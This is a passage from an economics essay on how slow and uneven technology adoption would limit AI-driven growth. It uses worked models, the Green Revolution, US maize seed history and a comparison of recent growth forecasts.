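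Slow spread lowers peak growth only because some users lag further behind than others. If every user were exactly ten years behind, the burst of growth would start ten years late, but output would still grow by 20 percent a year for ten years. The length of the burst also matters. If the best technology kept improving for 40 years, average growth would climb to 20 percent by year 20 and stay there for another 20 years. Slow adoption is therefore a much better argument against a short burst than against a long one.

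Averaging logarithms also makes peak growth look lower than it would in economic statistics, which add up dollars and so give more weight to users who are already ahead. If all users in this example start out equal, growth in their total output peaks at about 14 percent a year.

A low ceiling does more damage. If only a third of users ever adopt the technology, with the same spread of lags, the peak in average log output falls to about 3.1 percent a year:

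| Who adopts | Peak growth per year | When growth happens | Final output, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, at once | 20% | Years 0 to 10 | 6.2 |
| Everyone, ten years late | 20% | Years 10 to 20 | 6.2 |
| Everyone, with lags of 0 to 20 years | 9.5% | Years 0 to 30 | 6.2 |
| One third, with lags of 0 to 20 years | 3.1% | Years 0 to 30 | 1.8 |

These examples assume that the technology improves everything its users do. To see what happens when it doesn't, take a simple version of the weak-links model:

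output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

Here a is the output of tasks that improve by 20 percent a year forever, and b is the output of tasks that never improve. Both start at 1, and everyone adopts every improvement immediately. Total output grows by 9 percent in the first year, 2.8 percent in the tenth and 0.5 percent in the twentieth, and it never quite doubles. If the slow tasks improve by 2 percent a year instead, growth eventually settles at 2 percent, however much faster the other tasks improve.

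Jones and Tonetti find something similar in American history. They calculate that if private businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while their existing machines kept improving at the same rate, they would have lost 87 percent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks, so a stream of AI discoveries that all improve the same few tasks would add less and less.

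### What the Green Revolution added to incomes

*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) gives the best estimate of how a slowly spreading invention affected whole economies. It uses differences in when international research centers released the first high-yielding varieties of each crop: wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, sorghum in 1983 and cassava in 1984. The centers gave these varieties away, and the release dates didn't depend on any one country's economic prospects.

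The economists compared crops that had high-yielding varieties with crops that didn't have them yet in 90 developing countries. They also included nine minor crops that breeders had largely ignored, such as quinoa and buckwheat. Comparing crops within a country removes the effect of anything that helps or harms all of its crops equally, as in Hansen and Wingender's later study of GM crops. Before the first release, yields in both groups followed the same trend. Ten years after it, yields were 9 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, only about an eighth of the 75 percent gain after 40 years. The gain kept growing as more farmers adopted the new varieties and breeders released better ones.

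To estimate each country's gain, they weighted each crop's gain by its share of the country's harvest in the early 1960s. Countries that grew mostly wheat and rice gained more, and earlier, than countries that depended on cassava. On average, high-yielding varieties raised yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010, not counting any gains from moving land and workers.

Gollin and colleagues used the same differences between countries to estimate the effect on incomes. Countries that specialized in wheat, rice and maize had grown at about the same pace as others before 1965, but began to pull ahead about ten years later. They estimate that a ten-year delay would have reduced income per person in developing countries by 17 percent in 2010, or $1,273. The total loss over 45 years would have been $83 trillion, about as much as the world produces in a year.

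Incomes rose so much partly because many people in these countries were farmers. Once fewer farmers were needed to grow enough food, others moved to more productive jobs. Families also had fewer children, so a larger share of people were of working age, which accounts for about a fifth of the income gain. These estimates are uncertain and leave out effects on world food prices and trade, as well as any environmental damage.

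Such a large effect is compatible with slow spread because it built up over decades. A 44 percent gain over 45 years is only 0.8 percent a year. The study's highest estimate is that incomes in developing countries as a whole would have been 51 percent lower in 2010 without the Green Revolution. Even then, the new seeds would have added only about 1.6 percentage points to annual growth. The economists think this estimate is probably too high, because other breeders might eventually have developed similar varieties. But it illustrates that an invention can double people's incomes without causing explosive growth in any year.

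The study also shows how easily a forecaster can mistake a long delay in adoption for a limit on how many people will ever adopt. Scattered evidence suggests that adoption of high-yielding varieties in sub-Saharan Africa rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades, partly because improved cassava, sorghum and millet came late. Someone looking at the region's low adoption in 2000 might have concluded that most farmers there would never use the new seeds. The equivalent mistake in the worked example would be to assume that only a third of users will ever adopt, when the rest are 30 years behind.

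### Whether new seeds ever raised the trend

US farmers have had a series of improved seeds, with good statistics throughout, so their history can show whether a series of inventions makes growth accelerate. In the OECD chapter *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?*, Clancy finds that maize yields were stagnant before 1940 and have grown much faster since. Growth sped up around the time farmers switched to hybrids, but they were also buying tractors and, later, much more fertilizer.

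Between 1970 and 2021, yields rose by a steady 38.5 bushels an acre every 20 years, without accelerating again. As yields grew, that same increase became a smaller percentage gain. It is 48 percent on a field that yields 80 bushels an acre, but 28 percent on one that yields 140. Farmers began planting GM maize in the middle of this period and came to grow it on most of the country's maize land, yet yields kept rising by about the same number of bushels.

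Yields measure only part of the benefit of GM seed, which also saves farmers money on weeding and insecticide. Clancy cites a study by Ciliberto, Moschini and Perry, who found that farmers would pay an extra $5 to $17 an acre for a single GM trait. A better measure is total factor productivity, which is output divided by all inputs, including labor, land, machinery and chemicals. It used to rise by 40 to 50 percent every 20 years, or about 1.9 percent a year. More recently it has risen by 20 to 30 percent over 20 years, or about 1.1 percent a year. Two teams of economists who calculate it differently both find a slowdown, but they disagree about whether it began in the 1990s or the 2000s.

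The arrival of hybrid seeds may have helped raise the trend, but later seeds did not raise it again. Each successful variety follows its own S-curve, and one may start to rise as another levels off, so the curves added together can look like a steady line. The later seeds may still have been important, because growth might have slowed even more without them. AI discoveries could similarly keep growth at 2 percent rather than raise it to 20 percent.

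Clancy's explanation for the slowdown gives some reason to expect AI to be different. Spending on farm research stopped growing around 1980, and in many fields each further percentage gain takes more research than the last. Research takes about 20 years to have its largest effect on productivity, so farm productivity would have suffered from around 2000. If AI made research far cheaper, it would directly address this problem. Nothing in the past century of farming resembles a sudden thousandfold increase in research effort, so the steady trend is weak evidence of what such an increase would do.

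He also suggests that slower innovation elsewhere is affecting farming after a delay, since most of the ideas in farm patents come from outside agriculture. Productivity growth in the rest of the American economy increased through the 1940s and then declined, while on farms it increased through the 1980s before declining. Engines, electricity and new chemicals first had to reach the countryside, and researchers had to adapt them for farm use. Farms then had to merge to get the full benefit of technology that works best on a large scale. If this explanation is right, inventions took about 40 years to have their full effect in a different industry of the same rich country, which is longer than hybrid maize took to reach Alabama.

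The slowdown fits the weak-links model, but a shortage of research alone could also explain it, so this evidence doesn't prove that unimproved tasks held farming back.

### What current forecasts assume about adoption

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) reports the most detailed recent survey of growth forecasts, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They forecast US growth overall and under different assumptions about AI. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so respondents had to judge how quickly people would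 use it.

Economists expect the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, or by 3.5 percent if AI progress is rapid. They gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average. In that scenario, AI experts expect 5.3 percent growth and superforecasters expect 4 percent. No group's typical forecast is close to 20 percent. About three-quarters of the AI experts gave growth above 15.9 percent at most a 10 percent chance in the rapid scenario.

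The economists' most common explanation for such modest growth was slow and uneven adoption. They compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. The worked example can show how slow adoption would have to be. If the best technology improves by 20 percent a year for ten years, peak growth in average log output is:

peak = K × 1.82 / W

Here K is the share of users who ever adopt, and W, which must be at least ten, is the number of years over which their lags are spread. Economists expect growth to be 1.5 percentage points higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress. For delay alone to keep the peak down to 1.5 points, W would have to be about 120 years. If only a third of users ever adopted, about 40 years would be enough.

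Where a suitable seed was on sale and legal, American farmers usually adopted it in much less time than that. Slow adoption like that seen with seeds therefore isn't enough to explain the economists' forecasts. They must also expect low ceilings, a lot of work that AI can't improve, or a best technology that improves by much less than 20 percent a year, any of which could be true.

The groups' answers about AI use at work also suggest that they differ more about what AI will do for productivity than about how many people will use it. In the rapid scenario, economists expect 62 percent of working hours to involve generative AI in 2050 and AI experts expect 60 percent, but the AI experts expect much faster growth. Superforecasters expect only 33 percent, yet they forecast more growth than the economists do. This measure has a weakness, since a job that AI has taken over completely no longer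 has any working hours to count.

Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagree more about the effects of powerful AI than about whether it will arrive. Better evidence on adoption could therefore narrow the disagreement. The results may not represent all experts, since only 147 of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. The survey also closed in February 2026, so the forecasts don't reflect later developments in AI.

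The 2023 survey of AI researchers implies a much longer wait, since it put the full automation of labor 69 years after machines outperform people at every task. But the gap had been 104 years a year earlier, according to figures in Sarma and colleagues, and an estimate that changes this much in a year is hardly a reliable measure of how slowly people adopt technology.

Jones and Tonetti forecast slow growth for a different reason. In their model, firms give a task to a machine as soon as the machine is cheaper, so adoption has no lag. Growth is slow because machines still do some tasks badly. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth can't accelerate much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these weak links. If firms also took years to switch, as farmers and seed companies often did, the acceleration would come even later than the model predicts.

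The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) responds that Jones and Tonetti are far too cautious. It forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario, mainly because it predicts earlier automation.

| Forecast | Growth per year | What it assumes about adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5% in the late 2040s | People use generative AI in 40% of working hours by 2050 |
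| Economists, rapid AI progress | 3.5% in the late 2040s | 62% of working hours |
| Superforecasters, rapid AI progress | 4.0% in the late 2040s | 33% of working hours |
| AI experts, rapid AI progress | 5.3% in the late 2040s | 60% of working hours |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | 2.5% by 2075 | Firms switch as soon as a machine is cheaper |
| Jones and Tonetti, whole economy resembles computing | 13% by 2040 | The same, but machines improve much faster |
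| Bayesian Investor | At least 30% by 2040 | Automation comes earlier than in Jones and Tonetti |

Most of these forecasts are for the United States, so slow adoption in Africa or South Asia hardly affects them. It matters much more for world growth, and for models such as Latham-Proença's, in which poor countries automate ten years after rich ones.

Delay before release matters more when the forecast date is sooner. Even if AI did all the discovery work for a GM crop instantly, development and approval could still take about 12 years. A product with that delay would have to be discovered by 2028 to reach users by 2040. Growth of 30 percent by then would have to come almost entirely from AI doing existing work, software, and other discoveries that people can use within a few years.
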